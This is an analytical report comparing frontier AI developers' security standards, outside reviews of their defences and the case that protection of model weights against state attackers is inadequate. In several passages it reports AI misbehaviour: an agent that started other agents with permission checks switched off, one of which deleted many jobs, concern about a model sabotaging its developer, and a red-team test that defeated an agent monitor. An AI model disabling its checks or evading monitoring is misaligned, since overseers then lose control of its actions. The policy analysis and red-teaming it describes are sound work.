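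Frontier developers are in a better position than most organisations because they have the strongest models months before anyone else and can afford to use them on their own systems. Even so, AI probably makes basic defences inadequate against some criminals they would once have stopped. It makes less difference to controls that don't depend on the attacker's skill, such as cutting a server off from the internet or requiring a person's approval to access the weights. A company can test its defences by repeating its attack exercises with each new model, including unreleased ones. Testers in exercises before April 2026 probably didn't have anything as capable as Mythos Preview.

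## The security standards that companies and outside bodies have proposed

A security standard for AI is useful only if it makes clear which attackers a company should be able to stop. Most frontier developers have published their own standards, which usually require the company to protect a model to a certain level if the model can do a certain dangerous thing. Outside bodies have proposed stricter standards. The standards differ mainly in which attackers they cover, what a model must be able to do before they apply, who checks compliance, and what happens if a company falls short.

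### The attackers that ASL-3 leaves out

Anthropic adopted AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) in May 2025, aiming to be "highly protected against most attackers' attempts at stealing model weights". Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) lists these attackers: politically motivated hackers, criminal gangs, terrorist organisations, corporate spies, employees, and states running broad attacks not aimed specifically at Anthropic. The list excludes states that target Anthropic specifically, and about ten other groups with state-like resources that can build new attacks from zero-days.

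ASL-3 applies to models that could significantly help people with basic scientific training to obtain, make or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic had not established that Claude Opus 4, the first model it released under ASL-3, was that capable, but it applied the protections as a precaution because it couldn't rule out the possibility. Outside firms had audited an early design of the controls, but Anthropic itself judged whether it met the standard. Under the standard, 5 to 10% of employees were also expected to work on security. Anthropic reported 5.2%, which included "security-adjacent" roles.

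The most disputed exclusion concerns insiders. Until 14 May 2025, the only insiders Anthropic's policy explicitly excluded were highly sophisticated ones working for a state. On that day, shortly before it activated ASL-3, the company excluded all state-compromised insiders and all "sophisticated" ones. The term is misleading because Anthropic defines it by access rather than skill. It applies to anyone who has standing access to systems that process the weights or who can request temporary access. The standard therefore excludes an ordinary engineer with that access but covers a highly skilled thief in the finance department who lacks it, unless the thief works for a state.

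Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) gives the reasons in its list of past changes. For weapons, the company worried that large numbers of people might use a model without its safeguards. It thought a universal jailbreak, a way of phrasing requests that reliably gets past the safeguards, was more likely to cause this than theft, which only a few employees were in a position to commit. For models that can do AI research, it worried less about theft than about a model sabotaging the company from within.

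The first reason is incomplete, because a single thief who posts the weights online gives everyone a model without safeguards. Anthropic wrote in its ASL-3 report that stolen weights would allow the "persistent and unfettered access" that its safeguards against weapons are meant to prevent. The company also relaxed its security standard just before declaring that it had met it, which invites the suspicion that it would otherwise have failed. Anthropic relied on this change when it replied to the LessWrong post on cloud providers, which argued that the company was probably breaking its security commitments.

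In Anthropic's defence, it published the change and explained it. It also kept controls that work against insiders with access, such as requiring a second person's approval, but no longer promised that its defences against them would be good enough.

### From commitments to recommendations

ASL-3 was part of a planned series, and Anthropic meant to define ASL-4 and higher levels later. It had promised not to train or deploy a model capable of catastrophic harm unless its safeguards kept the risk acceptable. In February 2026 it gave up this approach. Anthropic now separates what it plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks every developer should do, which it works towards but doesn't commit to.

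The company gave three reasons. First, its tests couldn't clearly show whether a model had crossed a threshold. For example, its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but the results didn't prove that the risk was high. Laboratory trials took so long that stronger models were available before they finished. Second, governments had acted more slowly than it had hoped. Third, some of the higher protections might be "outright impossible" without collective action, a point for which it cited RAND's verdict on SL5. Anthropic could have defined the higher levels so that they were easy to meet, but it thought this would betray the spirit of the policy.

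Anthropic's old promise was less firm than it sounded. SaferAI, a nonprofit that grades companies' risk management, notes in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* that the 2025 policy already let the company lower its required safeguards if a competitor developed the same dangerous abilities without equivalent protection. The new policy makes this dependence on competitors much more prominent.

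Version 3.4, in force since 8 July 2026, shows how far apart the plan and the recommendations are on security:

| What the AI can do | Anthropic's own plan | Its recommendation for all developers |
|---|---|---|
| Help people with basic technical training make known chemical or biological weapons | ASL-3 or better | Precautions against opportunistic theft |
| Replace the rare experts needed to develop new weapons of this kind | At least ASL-3, applied to more uses | Roughly SL4 |
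| Automate AI research | Experimental projects on extreme security, and AI that checks complete records of the company's critical development work | Roughly SL4, with protection against insiders up to the chief executive |

Anthropic considers research automated if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. It also considers research automated if the pace of AI progress has doubled and AI plausibly caused the doubling. For example, if models normally improve ninefold in a year, by a measure that combines computing power and better methods, doubling the pace would mean two years' progress in one, or an 81-fold improvement.

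In July the company clarified that the second test isn't met if AI tools only keep progress at its usual speed when it would otherwise have slowed by half, because the overall pace hasn't risen. This makes sense if the worry is that AI progress will run out of control, but less sense for security, because a thief would gain just as much from those tools whether or not the company's own progress had sped up.

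Anthropic's recommendation of SL4 is also odd. It wants developers to show that stealing a model would not make even teams backed by the most capable states significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe. But RAND designed SL4 to stop those states' ordinary operations, not their top-priority ones, and a model that can automate AI research would obviously be a top priority. Anthropic would base the requirement on the strongest plausible attackers who are not bound by a credible industry-wide safety regime, so it could ask for more than SL4 if there is no such regime, or less if the most likely attackers had joined one.

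Anthropic's chief executive and its responsible scaling officer decide whether the company's safeguards are adequate. If their justification depends on competitors being just as risky, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that helps choose the board, must also approve. Outside reviewers with no financial interest in the company must examine a risk report if a model can automate research and the public version omits important information. Another outside firm checks about once a year whether Anthropic followed its own procedures, but not whether those procedures worked.

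Anthropic promises to delay a model that can automate research if it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model. It also promises a delay if it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model has contained the risk, while Anthropic's own protections are weaker than theirs. Neither condition will be easy to establish in a close race among secretive companies, and Anthropic admits that it will often lack the information. It adds that it would strongly consider pausing in other cases too.

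### Anthropic's roadmap

Anthropic publishes goals with dates instead of fixed requirements, and reports on whether it has met them. Its most ambitious security goal has been to find out whether it could do its work on isolated networks. In May 2026 it moved the deadline for the first phase from 15 May to 30 September so that staff could work on more ordinary improvements. It wrote that early discussions had left it "skeptical that isolated networks are a feasible path forward" within one to two years, by which time it thought powerful AI might exist.

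On 19 October the company reported that it had broadly achieved this goal. It had built prototype environments that imitate its main work under extreme security, and had run jobs in them to find out how much productivity it would lose. It gave no figure for the loss, and it had not focused on the physical security that a real version would need. It planned to run some finished models in isolated environments soon. This is progress since May, but running a finished model is the easier part, and a prototype doesn't show that hundreds of researchers could work under such security.

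A second project guards against tampering. Anthropic built a prototype that checks whether a model's answers come from the weights the company believes it is running. While developing it, the company began digitally signing all text that passes between its models and its internal systems. Anthropic has found one very rare, harmless fault through these signatures.

Most of the practical hardening falls under a broader goal. By 1 July 2027, Anthropic aims to have made "a strong majority" of the improvements on a list that it publishes only in part. In October it added the physical security of data centres, because it is building more of its own. In the same roadmap, Anthropic calls it plausible that AI could automate the work of large research teams as soon as early 2027. It expects to have met most of its goals by then, but on its own dates the hardening could finish several months after the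 models that need it most arrive.

Anthropic has so far reported its progress on the roadmap fairly honestly. It finished one goal, on finding ways past its filters, more than two months early. It postponed another and retired a third, and disclosed both changes. An outsider still can't tell whether a missing item on the security list is trivial or serious.

### OpenAI's threshold in practice

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* commits the company not to deploy a model with "High" capability in a dangerous field until it has sufficiently reduced the risks. If a model reaches "Critical" capability, the framework also requires safeguards during development, even if OpenAI doesn't plan to release it. A group of OpenAI leaders recommends the safeguards, senior management accepts or rejects the advice, and a committee of the board oversees the process.

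The weak point of the 2025 version was that it did not yet specify any response to capabilities at the higher threshold, Critical, as the commentary *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* noted. OpenAI had to come up with one in August 2026. Its *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities*, published on 7 August, announced that the company could no longer rule out that its coming Astra model was Critical for cybersecurity. A model reaches this level if it can, for instance, find zero-days in many well-protected systems and turn them into working attacks without human help. OpenAI strengthened the protection of its weights and paused any work on Astra that did not meet the new requirements.

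OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), dated 18 August, reports that the company paused one kind of training for its latest models for two weeks. Its largest planned run was still on hold, and many other jobs had to wait until engineers had moved them to more secure systems. The new monitoring used about a fifth as much computing power as the work it monitored. On 1 September the company confirmed in *Path to Astra* (2026) that the model was Critical. It released the model two days later, 27 days after the first announcement, according to its *Safety overview* (2026).

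This is the best evidence so far that a voluntary threshold can stop work at a company in a close race. But it came just after the Hugging Face incident, and OpenAI might have been less strict otherwise. The company wrote the detailed requirements after the model had reached the threshold, and decided for itself when it had met them. Most of the measures it described keep a model from breaking out. Isolated networks and fewer standing permissions also make it harder for a spy to break in, but OpenAI did not name a class of outside attacker that these measures should stop. It has said it will revise the framework.

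### Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and xAI

Google DeepMind comes closest to specifying which attackers its security should stop, because it ties dangerous capabilities to RAND's security levels. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, which assessed the 2025 versions of the frameworks, also credits the company with explaining its choices. For instance, Google DeepMind recommends "substantially strengthened" security for models that could help a thief build even more powerful ones, because their theft would make it harder for society to adapt.

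Some of the security levels in Google's framework are low. Nevo points out in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* that an early 2025 version set only SL2 as the standard for models that could substantially help someone cause mass casualties. SL2 does not account for criminal syndicates or insiders. Anthropic's ASL-3, which applies to a similar danger, covers attacks by organised criminals and most staff. Google's actual defences may be much better than SL2, since the company has fought off state hackers for many years. But a framework should commit a company to a minimum, and Google's minimum is lower than Anthropic's.

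Under the 2025 version of its framework, Meta instead gives only a small number of experts access to models at the highest level of risk. Meta also promises to stop development if its safeguards fail, but only for a model that would "uniquely enable" one of the catastrophes it lists. If a competitor's model could do the same, the promise might not apply. Several companies could then each decide that their own model makes no difference.

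Microsoft described its protections in more detail than most companies and tied them to how capable a model is. xAI wrote that it had "implemented appropriate information security standards" but gave no details. It said it "may" temporarily shut down a system if the risks were "material and unjustifiable". A draft of its framework had specific capability thresholds, but xAI removed them from the final version in August 2025. According to SaferAI, Grok 4, which xAI had released the month before, already exceeded the draft's thresholds on tests of hacking ability.

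### A draft standard for stopping states

None of the company frameworks describes in detail what it would take to stop a state's top-priority operation. The SL5 Task Force tries to describe this in its draft standard of March 2026. The project belongs to a nonprofit, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*. Its technical group had grown to 100 people by the time of the draft. Thiergart and colleagues thank OpenAI's security chief and a deputy security chief of Anthropic, among others, for contributing to the draft, but the contributors did not necessarily endorse it.

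The draft contains 43 controls in ten families, such as access control, personnel and supply chains. It builds on the US government's NIST 800-53 catalogue and sets out only what an AI company would have to add or change, so companies that already follow the catalogue can adopt it more easily. The draft is deliberately incomplete and concentrates on buildings, hardware and staff, because these take years to prepare. The aim is that by 2028 or 2029 a developer could switch to SL5 within six months of deciding to.

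Under the draft, the company does its most sensitive work on a network with no outside connections. That network contains "weight enclaves", groups of machines that can read the weights. Each enclave must fit in one building, and hardware limits how much data can leave it. Researchers can't write and run code interactively in an enclave. Every program must pass tests and be digitally signed before it runs there. AI agents can run their experiments elsewhere on the isolated network, in closed-off environments.

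These rules could make some current methods impossible. Developers may want to train one model across several data centres, which requires the sites to exchange huge amounts of data. They would have to carry any data above the limit between buildings on encrypted drives. Thiergart and colleagues suggest that some training might still work if the sites exchanged updates this way once a day, but they call the idea speculative.

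The building rules come from the standards for rooms where American officials handle intelligence secrets. The walls, floor and ceiling form a continuous barrier that blocks sound and radio signals, and there are normally no windows. People enter through a pair of interlocking doors, and at least two people with the highest clearance must be present at all times. A developer that wants chips that resist physical tampering has to persuade the manufacturer to make them that way early in the design.

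The draft sets five levels of vetting and monitoring for staff. Thiergart and colleagues call this the closest a private company can get to government clearances, but leave open whether it is strong enough. To guard against poisoned data, companies would also have to hold and screen everything that enters the network, but Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge that no known method reliably catches malicious content from a sophisticated attacker.

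The draft goes further than RAND's 2024 study because it covers sabotage and algorithmic secrets as well as theft. It also conflicts with Anthropic's recommendations. Thiergart and colleagues describe a company approaching fully automated AI research as a primary use case for SL5, while Anthropic asks for roughly SL4 at about the same point. The task force seems to have the better argument, because such a company's model is the one a state would most want to steal. SL4 may be the more realistic target for 2027, but it may not be enough.

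The draft's weakest part is its provision for checking compliance. It has the company's own chief security officer or site manager accredit each secure room, whereas in government an official does this. The company also decides which of its models need SL5. Both choices are understandable in a first draft that needs the companies' cooperation, but they would have to change before an outsider could rely on a company's claim to have reached SL5.

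### What governments ask for

Governments have so far asked for much less. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires a company to set a "security goal" that names the attackers its protections should stop. These must include insiders, outsiders who do not work for a state, and any other attackers the company should expect, given what its models can do. The code exempts a model if anyone can already download a more capable one, since stealing it would then gain little.

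As written, the rule on insiders is stricter than ASL-3 because it makes no exception for people with access to the weights. But it does not specify how likely the protections must be to work, or require a company to plan for a state's best hackers.

OpenAI wrote its *Frontier Governance Framework* to meet the European code and California's SB 53. The framework lists encryption, approval by several people, limits on outgoing traffic, staff screening and outside tests, but it does not name the attackers that these measures should stop. It is a public summary of a fuller document that may name them, in which case a regulator could hold OpenAI to a security goal that the public cannot see.

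California requires large developers to publish a framework and can fine them up to $1 million each time they violate it. SaferAI notes that it is legally unclear what counts as a violation. The law also gives companies a reason to promise little, since they can be fined only for violating what their frameworks promise. The fine is small for a company that spends hundreds of millions of dollars on a model.

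In July 2026, NIST and the federal government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation published draft guidance, *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (Guo and Tomlinson, 2026), which applies experience with supercomputers to AI data centres. It was open for comment until 25 September. The law firm Wiley, in *A New Framework for AI Data Center Security*, expects that the final version could be included in government purchasing rules and contracts, as NIST 800-53 was. That would give it some force without a new law, at least for companies that want to sell to the government.

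The Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* found that, outside classified settings, existing rules for data centres rarely do enough about secrets that leak through a machine's radio emissions and similar signals. It advises companies to start from NIST's controls for high-impact systems until there is a standard made for AI, and to record where AI hardware needs something different, much as the SL5 draft does.

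In 2025 Nevo proposed a national effort that would go much further. He argued that the market would not produce enough security, because a company bears only part of the harm from a theft and falls behind if it spends heavily on security when its competitors don't. He said the government should take two to three years to develop the security that no company will. The White House would coordinate the effort. DARPA, the military's research agency, would find ways to rewrite insecure software automatically, and other agencies would fund research on tamper-resistant hardware and map where every component comes from. The NSA, the CIA and the military's Cyber Command would test important AI systems every quarter by attacking them with real zero-days, break-ins and deception.

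The most expensive part would be a data centre built to SL5, which would cost tens of billions of dollars at full scale. Nevo suggests starting with a feasibility study and small pilot sites that only run finished models. The government would own the full-scale centre and run it in partnership with companies, as it does with its national laboratories.

He wants the tools for SL5 to be ready in case models become important enough to need them, but he does not ask companies to adopt it now. The plan is easier to support because it need not slow AI research before then. But it postpones the hardest decision, which is when to adopt SL5. Someone would have to decide that later, probably in the middle of a race, and a company could always argue that SL5 wasn't needed yet.

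### The standards compared

| Standard | Attackers covered | Attackers left out | What triggers it | Who checks | What follows from failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's ASL-3 | Criminals, terrorists, corporate spies, untargeted state attacks, staff without access to weights | States that target the company, about ten similar groups, staff with access to weights | Significant help with weapons for people with basic scientific training | Anthropic, with outside audits and tests | Until 2026, no training or release; now Anthropic reports important changes |
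| Anthropic's advice to the industry | The strongest plausible attackers, and insiders up to the chief executive | Those bound by a credible safety regime | Automated AI research (and, for outside attackers, new chemical or biological weapons) | Ideally regulators or auditors; for now Anthropic, with some outside review | Delay, but only in certain competitive situations |
| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework | No class named as the target | Not stated | High or Critical capability | OpenAI's leaders and a board committee | No release; at Critical, limits on development |
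| Google DeepMind's framework in 2025 | Those matching the RAND level for each capability | Stronger attackers | "Critical capability levels" | Google DeepMind | No firm commitment to stop |
| The EU's code | Insiders, non-state outsiders and other attackers the company expects | Up to the company, within those limits | A general-purpose model with systemic risk | The EU AI Office | Possible action under the EU's AI Act |
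| The SL5 draft | Top-priority operations of the most capable states | No class of attacker; specific defences against misaligned AI come later | The company decides | The company's own security chief or site manager | Nothing, because adoption is voluntary |

The most demanding standards are the least binding. The SL5 draft covers the strongest attackers, but no company has to follow it. Anthropic recommends SL4 to the industry but commits itself to ASL-3. The standards also tend to exclude attacks by a state that has singled out a company, perhaps with help from an engineer who works there. No company has promised to meet a standard that covers such attacks.

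### How SaferAI graded the frameworks

SaferAI made the most detailed comparison of the company documents. Its researchers scored 12 frameworks on 65 criteria they adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic came first with 34% and OpenAI second with 33%. The median was 18%, and the lowest score was Cohere's 8%.

SaferAI's scores on security are more informative than its totals. It gave companies separate scores for how clearly they define the security they are aiming for and how well they describe the measures they will take. Meta got 75% for the aim and 10% for the measures, while OpenAI got 10% for the aim and 40% for the measures. SaferAI found that OpenAI described its measures for High capability in detail, which seems to contradict Nevo, who wrote that OpenAI made no commitment to any concrete security measure. The separate scores explain this apparent contradiction,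 because unless a company defines its aim, outsiders cannot tell whether the measures it lists are sufficient.

Amazon described its security measures best, scoring 74%. Its description filled nearly three pages and named specific encryption standards. No company did well at showing that its measures would be enough. Amazon scored 50% for using mathematical proof on some of its measures, and most companies scored 10% or less. Only Anthropic and OpenAI described any substantial outside check of whether their security met the required level, and each scored 25%.

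These scores should be read with caution. SaferAI graded the companies' documents rather than their defences, so a company with excellent security and a short framework scores badly. Even a poor promise earned credit. The grades also involve judgment. AI Lab Watch, another project that rates the companies, gave Meta 5% and Google DeepMind 20%, while SaferAI gave them 21% and 20%. SaferAI had also helped write the framework of G42, an Emirati company that got the highest mark for defining its security aims, though the researchers disclosed this. They assessed Anthropic's policy as it stood before the February 2026 rewrite, and the new version would probably score differently.

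The most useful figure may be what SaferAI calls the peer ceiling, the 54% that a company would score if it copied the best existing practice on every criterion. That is three times the median score. Each practice is already in at least one company's framework, so the others cannot easily argue that it is impossible.

### Is it fair to call this "trust us"?

A critic could object that the company standards rely on trust, since the company usually chooses which attackers to plan for, judges whether it has succeeded, and can change the terms. In 2025 Nevo concluded from the leading companies' public commitments that the companies "do not currently plan to robustly secure their systems". SaferAI found the frameworks more useful for a company's own planning than for holding it to account.

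The companies' best reply is that no firm can protect itself against states on its own. Anthropic argues that if it paused to improve its protections while others carried on, the least careful developers would set the pace, and the world might end up less safe. The earlier example gives this some support. If four companies each face a 5% yearly risk of theft, perfect security at one of them would cut the chance of at least one theft within three years only from 46% to 37%. The benefit would be larger if that company had by far the best model.

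The critics accept much of this. Nevo's case for a national effort starts from the same two problems, competition and harm to others. Thiergart and colleagues doubt that private vetting can keep out a state's agents. A company that promised today to reach SL5 on its own by a fixed date probably couldn't keep that promise.

But the reply doesn't excuse everything the frameworks leave out, because a company can name the attackers it expects to stop, set dates for improvements, and have outsiders test the result without help from a government or a competitor. Anthropic publishes dates, Google DeepMind uses levels that outsiders can look up, Amazon describes its measures, and OpenAI has stopped work when a model crossed a threshold, but no company does all four well.

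Companies reasonably worry that disclosing gaps in their security would help attackers. That justifies withholding technical details, but hardly justifies withholding which classes of attacker a company can't yet stop. Customers and governments would learn a great deal from that disclosure, while a foreign intelligence service would learn little. A firm promise can also turn out to be badly designed, as Anthropic found with its ambiguous thresholds. In that case, the company can announce a change publicly well before it takes effect, preferably with the agreement of someone outside the company.

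Conditional promises could solve part of the competitive problem. Anthropic has promised to match its competitors' protections for the most capable models if it has strong evidence that all of them have contained the risk. If the others made the same promise, none would have to go first and fall behind. For this to work, each company would need to know how good the others' security is, which none will reveal to a competitor. An inspector they all trust could check each company's security without passing on the details.

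Governments are the obvious candidates to appoint an outside inspector, and some of the companies now say they want rules. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* calls on governments to require frontier developers to secure their systems, and Anthropic has proposed compulsory attack exercises. Such a law would weaken the excuse that security puts a company at a disadvantage. It would have to name the class of attacker that companies must defend against and give someone outside the companies the power to check, because a duty to have "appropriate" security would still let companies decide how much is enough.

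## Where the companies stand, and the argument over whether it is enough

On 4 December 2026, the Financial Times reported that security reviews had put both OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below SL3, the middle of RAND's five security levels. A company at SL3 should be able to keep out criminal syndicates and lone insiders, but not a capable state. No other public rating of frontier developers is as specific. But the newspaper relied on two unnamed people who knew the results, and Reuters could not verify its account.

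### The reviews and Anthropic's objection

Brianna Rosen, who worked at the White House's National Security Council and has studied both companies' security, told the Financial Times that they were "not even fully at Rand SL-3" and well below what they would need against China. Anne Neuberger, a former deputy national security adviser who led intelligence operations at the NSA, thought the companies' spending on security didn't match what they say about the dangers of AI, and said they "should frankly be required to do a lot more".

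Anthropic objected that RAND had made its assessments without access to the company's internal systems. The objection is reasonable. An outsider can't account for secret controls or forgotten old servers, so the rating could be too high or too low. But the objection matters mostly for whether Anthropic is at SL3 or slightly below it, and so for how well the company would hold up against criminals and insiders. Anthropic largely agrees with its critics about how well it would hold up against states.

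In its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic said that sophisticated insiders and states that attack with new chains of zero-days were outside the scope of its protections. According to rud.is, it added that no frontier developer, including Anthropic, meets the standard of protecting against these attackers, though it is investing heavily to do so. This is better evidence about Anthropic's own security than the leaked ratings, because the company can see all of its own systems and has a commercial reason to claim the opposite. It is weaker evidence about other developers, because Anthropic can't inspect their systems and its own gap looks less embarrassing if everyone has the same one.

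The admission also helps explain a rating just below SL3. RAND puts a lone insider in the same class as ten professional hackers, so a company at SL3 should be able to stop an engineer who already has access to the weights. Anthropic doesn't promise that in its own standard, ASL-3, so its written aim is slightly lower than SL3, even if some of its controls are stronger than SL3 requires.

### What other assessors could see

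Few outsiders have examined a frontier developer's defences from the inside. In February and March 2026, a tester from METR, a group that evaluates AI models, spent three weeks trying to defeat the system that monitors Anthropic's AI agents. The tester found several weaknesses that Anthropic hadn't known about, and the company has fixed some of them. The test didn't cover how Anthropic protects its model weights, but it suggests that a serious outside test of those controls would find weaknesses too.

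Anthropic's account of an accident with its own agents supports the same conclusion. As rud.is summarises it, an employee whose AI use nobody was logging gave an agent an open-ended task on a computing cluster with very sensitive resources. Old instructions led the agent to start other agents with their permission checks switched off, and one of those deleted a large number of jobs. Anthropic found out because the jobs were gone. It thinks the agent meant to delete only its own work but has no monitoring record to confirm this. New controls would very likely have blocked the agents, but the company's monitoring still doesn't cover every employee or all use of sensitive clusters. A spy with that employee's login could have used the same gap and would have avoided deleting anything that might alert the company.

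An independent body could examine such gaps further. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps choose Anthropic's board, can request an outside review of the company's risk reports, but Zvi notes that it did not request one for the August report.

Researchers from the Indian firm Hacktron used Claude to help them break into OpenAI without any inside access. CBS News presented the break-in as a sign of how vulnerable frontier developers are. A real break-in is usually better evidence than an opinion. But an attacker who gets into a company's outer systems is still a long way from the model weights, which can remain secure.

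The remaining estimates are rougher. *Closing the AI Security Gap*, an essay on the security of companies' internal models, puts frontier companies in general at roughly SL3. The talk *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights* puts most of them at SL2 or SL3. In 2024 the consultancy Gladstone AI, which advises US agencies, spoke to insiders at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and other companies. The Washington Times (2024) used the word "pitiful" to sum up its findings on some of these companies. That assessment is old, and the companies have hired many security staff since. The newer estimates agree with the December reviews, but they all use RAND's scale and may draw on some of the same conversations, so they shouldn't be counted as independent findings.

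The LessWrong post on cloud providers raised a dispute over whether Anthropic has met even its own standard for protection against corporate spies. Outsiders can't settle it from Anthropic's 2025 account of its ASL-3 controls, because the answer depends on what an executive at a cloud provider could do in practice. Neither side claims that ASL-3 would stop a determined state.

### Google, Meta, xAI and the Chinese developers

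No comparable rating of Google, Meta, xAI or any Chinese developer appears to be public. Google has by far the longest experience of fighting off state hackers, and it may well be ahead of the two companies in the December reviews. But it also failed to notice for 19 months that an engineer was taking its chip designs. There is very little other public evidence for ranking Google.

At Meta, even senior vice-presidents need approval to visit the building that houses its most advanced AI group, Constantin reports. This helps protect against a visitor with a hidden camera, but not against someone who breaks in through the network. xAI has published so little about its security that outsiders have almost no basis for judging it. Its defences may be good, but a customer or regulator would be unwise to assume so.

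Several leading Chinese developers publish the weights of many of their models, so a spy can download those. But they still have unreleased models and training methods to protect. The United States is among the foreign states most likely to want them, and RAND would surely count it among the most capable attackers. If these companies are no better protected than OpenAI and Anthropic, American intelligence could probably break in. Anyone worried about misuse has as much reason to worry about a dangerous model being stolen from a Chinese company as from an American one.

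### The case for inadequacy

People who think present security isn't enough usually rely on four claims:

1. The theft of a leading model, or tampering with one, would do grave harm.
2. Capable states will make such an operation a priority.
3. Present defences do not stop them.
4. The companies cannot raise those defences in time.

The argument works only if all four claims are true. Someone who gives each claim an 80% chance, assuming the ones before it are true, should give the whole argument about a 41% chance. At 60% each, the figure is 13%. So a person can find every claim plausible and still think the argument is probably wrong.

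That person may still want much better security. Whether security is adequate depends on how much risk of loss people will tolerate, and few would accept a 13% chance that nothing would stop a hostile state from getting a dangerous model. Critics of the argument often show only that one of its steps is uncertain. To refute it, they have to show that a step is very unlikely or that the harm would be small.

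### Would a theft do grave harm?

Open models make theft less important. If anyone can download an equally good model within a year, as Bengio and colleagues estimated, a thief gains a lead of only months. That lead may be even shorter for some skills. Anthropic offers Claude Mythos 5 only by invitation, but according to rud.is, GLM 5.3, a Chinese model without comparable restrictions, is just as capable. If that is right, a thief would gain little by stealing Mythos 5.

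But a thief inside the company could take a model that outsiders cannot use. Anthropic's August report describes a model for internal use only, which Zvi thinks was probably the best in the world. The model scored 62.8% on a test of how well a model can substitute for the company's researchers, against 50.3% for Mythos 5. On a broader index of ability, its lead was only about a month of progress, though Zvi suspects that this figure is too low. Comparing open models with the best products on sale therefore understates a thief's lead, though it is unclear by how much.

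A few months can also be long enough to do damage. An attacker using a model to find software flaws only has to find them before defenders fix them, and most of the serious flaws that Mythos Preview found in open-source software were still unfixed weeks later. Open models also don't reduce the harm from tampering, since a bank that relies on a secretly altered model is no safer when a good free one exists.

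A thief also needs computing power. Serving a leading model to millions of people takes many thousands of chips, so a country short of chips couldn't gain a whole AI industry by stealing a model file. But misusing a stolen model can be cheap. One copy of a trillion-parameter model fits on about 25 of NVIDIA's H100 chips. Mythos Preview's search of the OpenBSD operating system cost less than $20,000, so a hundred searches of that size would cost less than $2 million, which any intelligence service could afford.

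Research falls somewhere in between. A state that used a stolen model to automate its AI research would need chips to run the model and more chips to run the resulting experiments. With a tenth of the victim's chips, it might gain much less from the weights than the victim does, but it would still progress faster than it could without the weights.

### Will states make it a priority?

In September 2026 Chen Yixin, head of China's Ministry of State Security, named Claude Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber as signs of a "disruptive upgrade" in hacking. Martin notes that Chen did not allege that anyone had used them against China. If Chen believes his own claim, he has an obvious reason to want a copy of such a model, if only to find the flaws in China's systems before others do.

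Constantin mentions that an OpenAI meeting room was bugged, and quotes the head of Strider, an intelligence firm, who says that large technology companies are now targets "in the same way" as countries. Strider has an interest in alarming its customers, but researchers at Harvard and Berkeley have catalogued more than 300 severe cases of Chinese cyber-espionage and theft of intellectual property between 1995 and 2024, or about ten a year, so AI is unlikely to be an exception.

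The best reason for doubt is that distillation takes fewer resources. Anthropic says Chinese companies have already distilled Claude on a very large scale. A government whose companies can copy much of a model through fake accounts may prefer to save its best hackers for military targets.

However, distillation copies a model imperfectly, and only if the distiller can query it. A company wants a product nearly as good as Claude and can live with some missing skills, but an intelligence service may want exactly the skills that the developer has blocked.

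Stealing a model may cost less than training one. On RAND's scale, an OC4 operation costs up to $10 million. If one in ten succeeded, each stolen model would cost at most $100 million on average, while developing a leading model costs hundreds of millions. Some of the failed attempts might cause a diplomatic row, but that risk has rarely stopped states from spying.

### Do present defences stop them?

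A company rated SL3 could still withstand some state operations. Some of the specialists RAND interviewed thought SL3 would be enough to stop any attacker. A company can also be average in most respects but unusually strong in the one that matters, for example by tightly limiting how fast data can leave the servers that hold its weights. No theft of a frontier developer's weights is publicly known.

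One difficulty is that states can keep trying. RAND estimates that the most capable states can each run more than 100 OC4 operations a year. The table shows the chance that at least one operation against a single company succeeds in a year, assuming the operations are independent and equally likely to succeed.

| Chance that one operation succeeds | 5 operations | 20 operations | 100 operations |
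|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.5% | 2% | 10% |
| 1% | 5% | 18% | 63% |
| 5% | 23% | 64% | 99% |

A company that stops 99 out of 100 such operations would still have an 18% chance of losing something important within a year if it faced 20 attempts in that time. The true chance is probably lower, because attempts are not independent. Monitoring that stops a state's first attempt will also make its next one harder, and the company may learn from each failed attempt. Even so, the defences have to be extremely good to hold against a state willing to use much of its capacity.

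The record of government networks isn't encouraging either. On 4 December, the same day as the report on OpenAI and Anthropic, The New York Times reported that hackers tied to China were suspected of breaking into several US agencies. AsiaOne's *China-linked hackers used AI to breach US agencies, NYT reports* (2026) says the targets included sensitive networks used by the CIA and FBI, and the hackers used an AI-powered tool called Artex, which can automate attacks on many organisations. These are officials' suspicions, and the sensitive networks were not necessarily isolated. If the officials are right, the same attackers would probably have a fair chance against a company at SL3.

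Anthropic's own admission makes this the best supported of the four claims, at least for Anthropic. Anyone who rejects it must believe that the company is too pessimistic about its own defences. That is possible, since security teams tend to worry, but it would be strange for an outsider to be confident of it.

### Can the companies improve in time?

Whether the defences will be ready in time depends on how soon models become dangerous enough to need protection from states. Anthropic considers it plausible that AI could automate the work of large research teams as soon as early 2027. The SL5 Task Force hopes to make SL5 achievable by 2028 or 2029. If both dates hold, the models will arrive at least a year before the defences. In 2025, Thiergart gave the industry one or two years to simplify its systems, a period that ends in 2027 at the latest.

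More money and effort could shorten the wait. Neuberger's criticism implies this, since a company that "could do a lot more" hasn't reached the limit of what is possible. Both companies have also acted quickly when alarmed. OpenAI stopped and moved large amounts of work within weeks in August, and Anthropic reassigned about 150 engineers. Rosen wants the government to help by providing classified threat assessments and specialised expertise, which no company can buy.

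If all this cut the time to SL5 by a third, a company that would otherwise reach it in December 2028 would reach it in about April 2028, still a year after Anthropic's earliest date for automated research. Some of the work, especially on chips and buildings, is hard to speed up. The companies could probably install many of the SL4 controls sooner, which would at least make ordinary state operations much harder.

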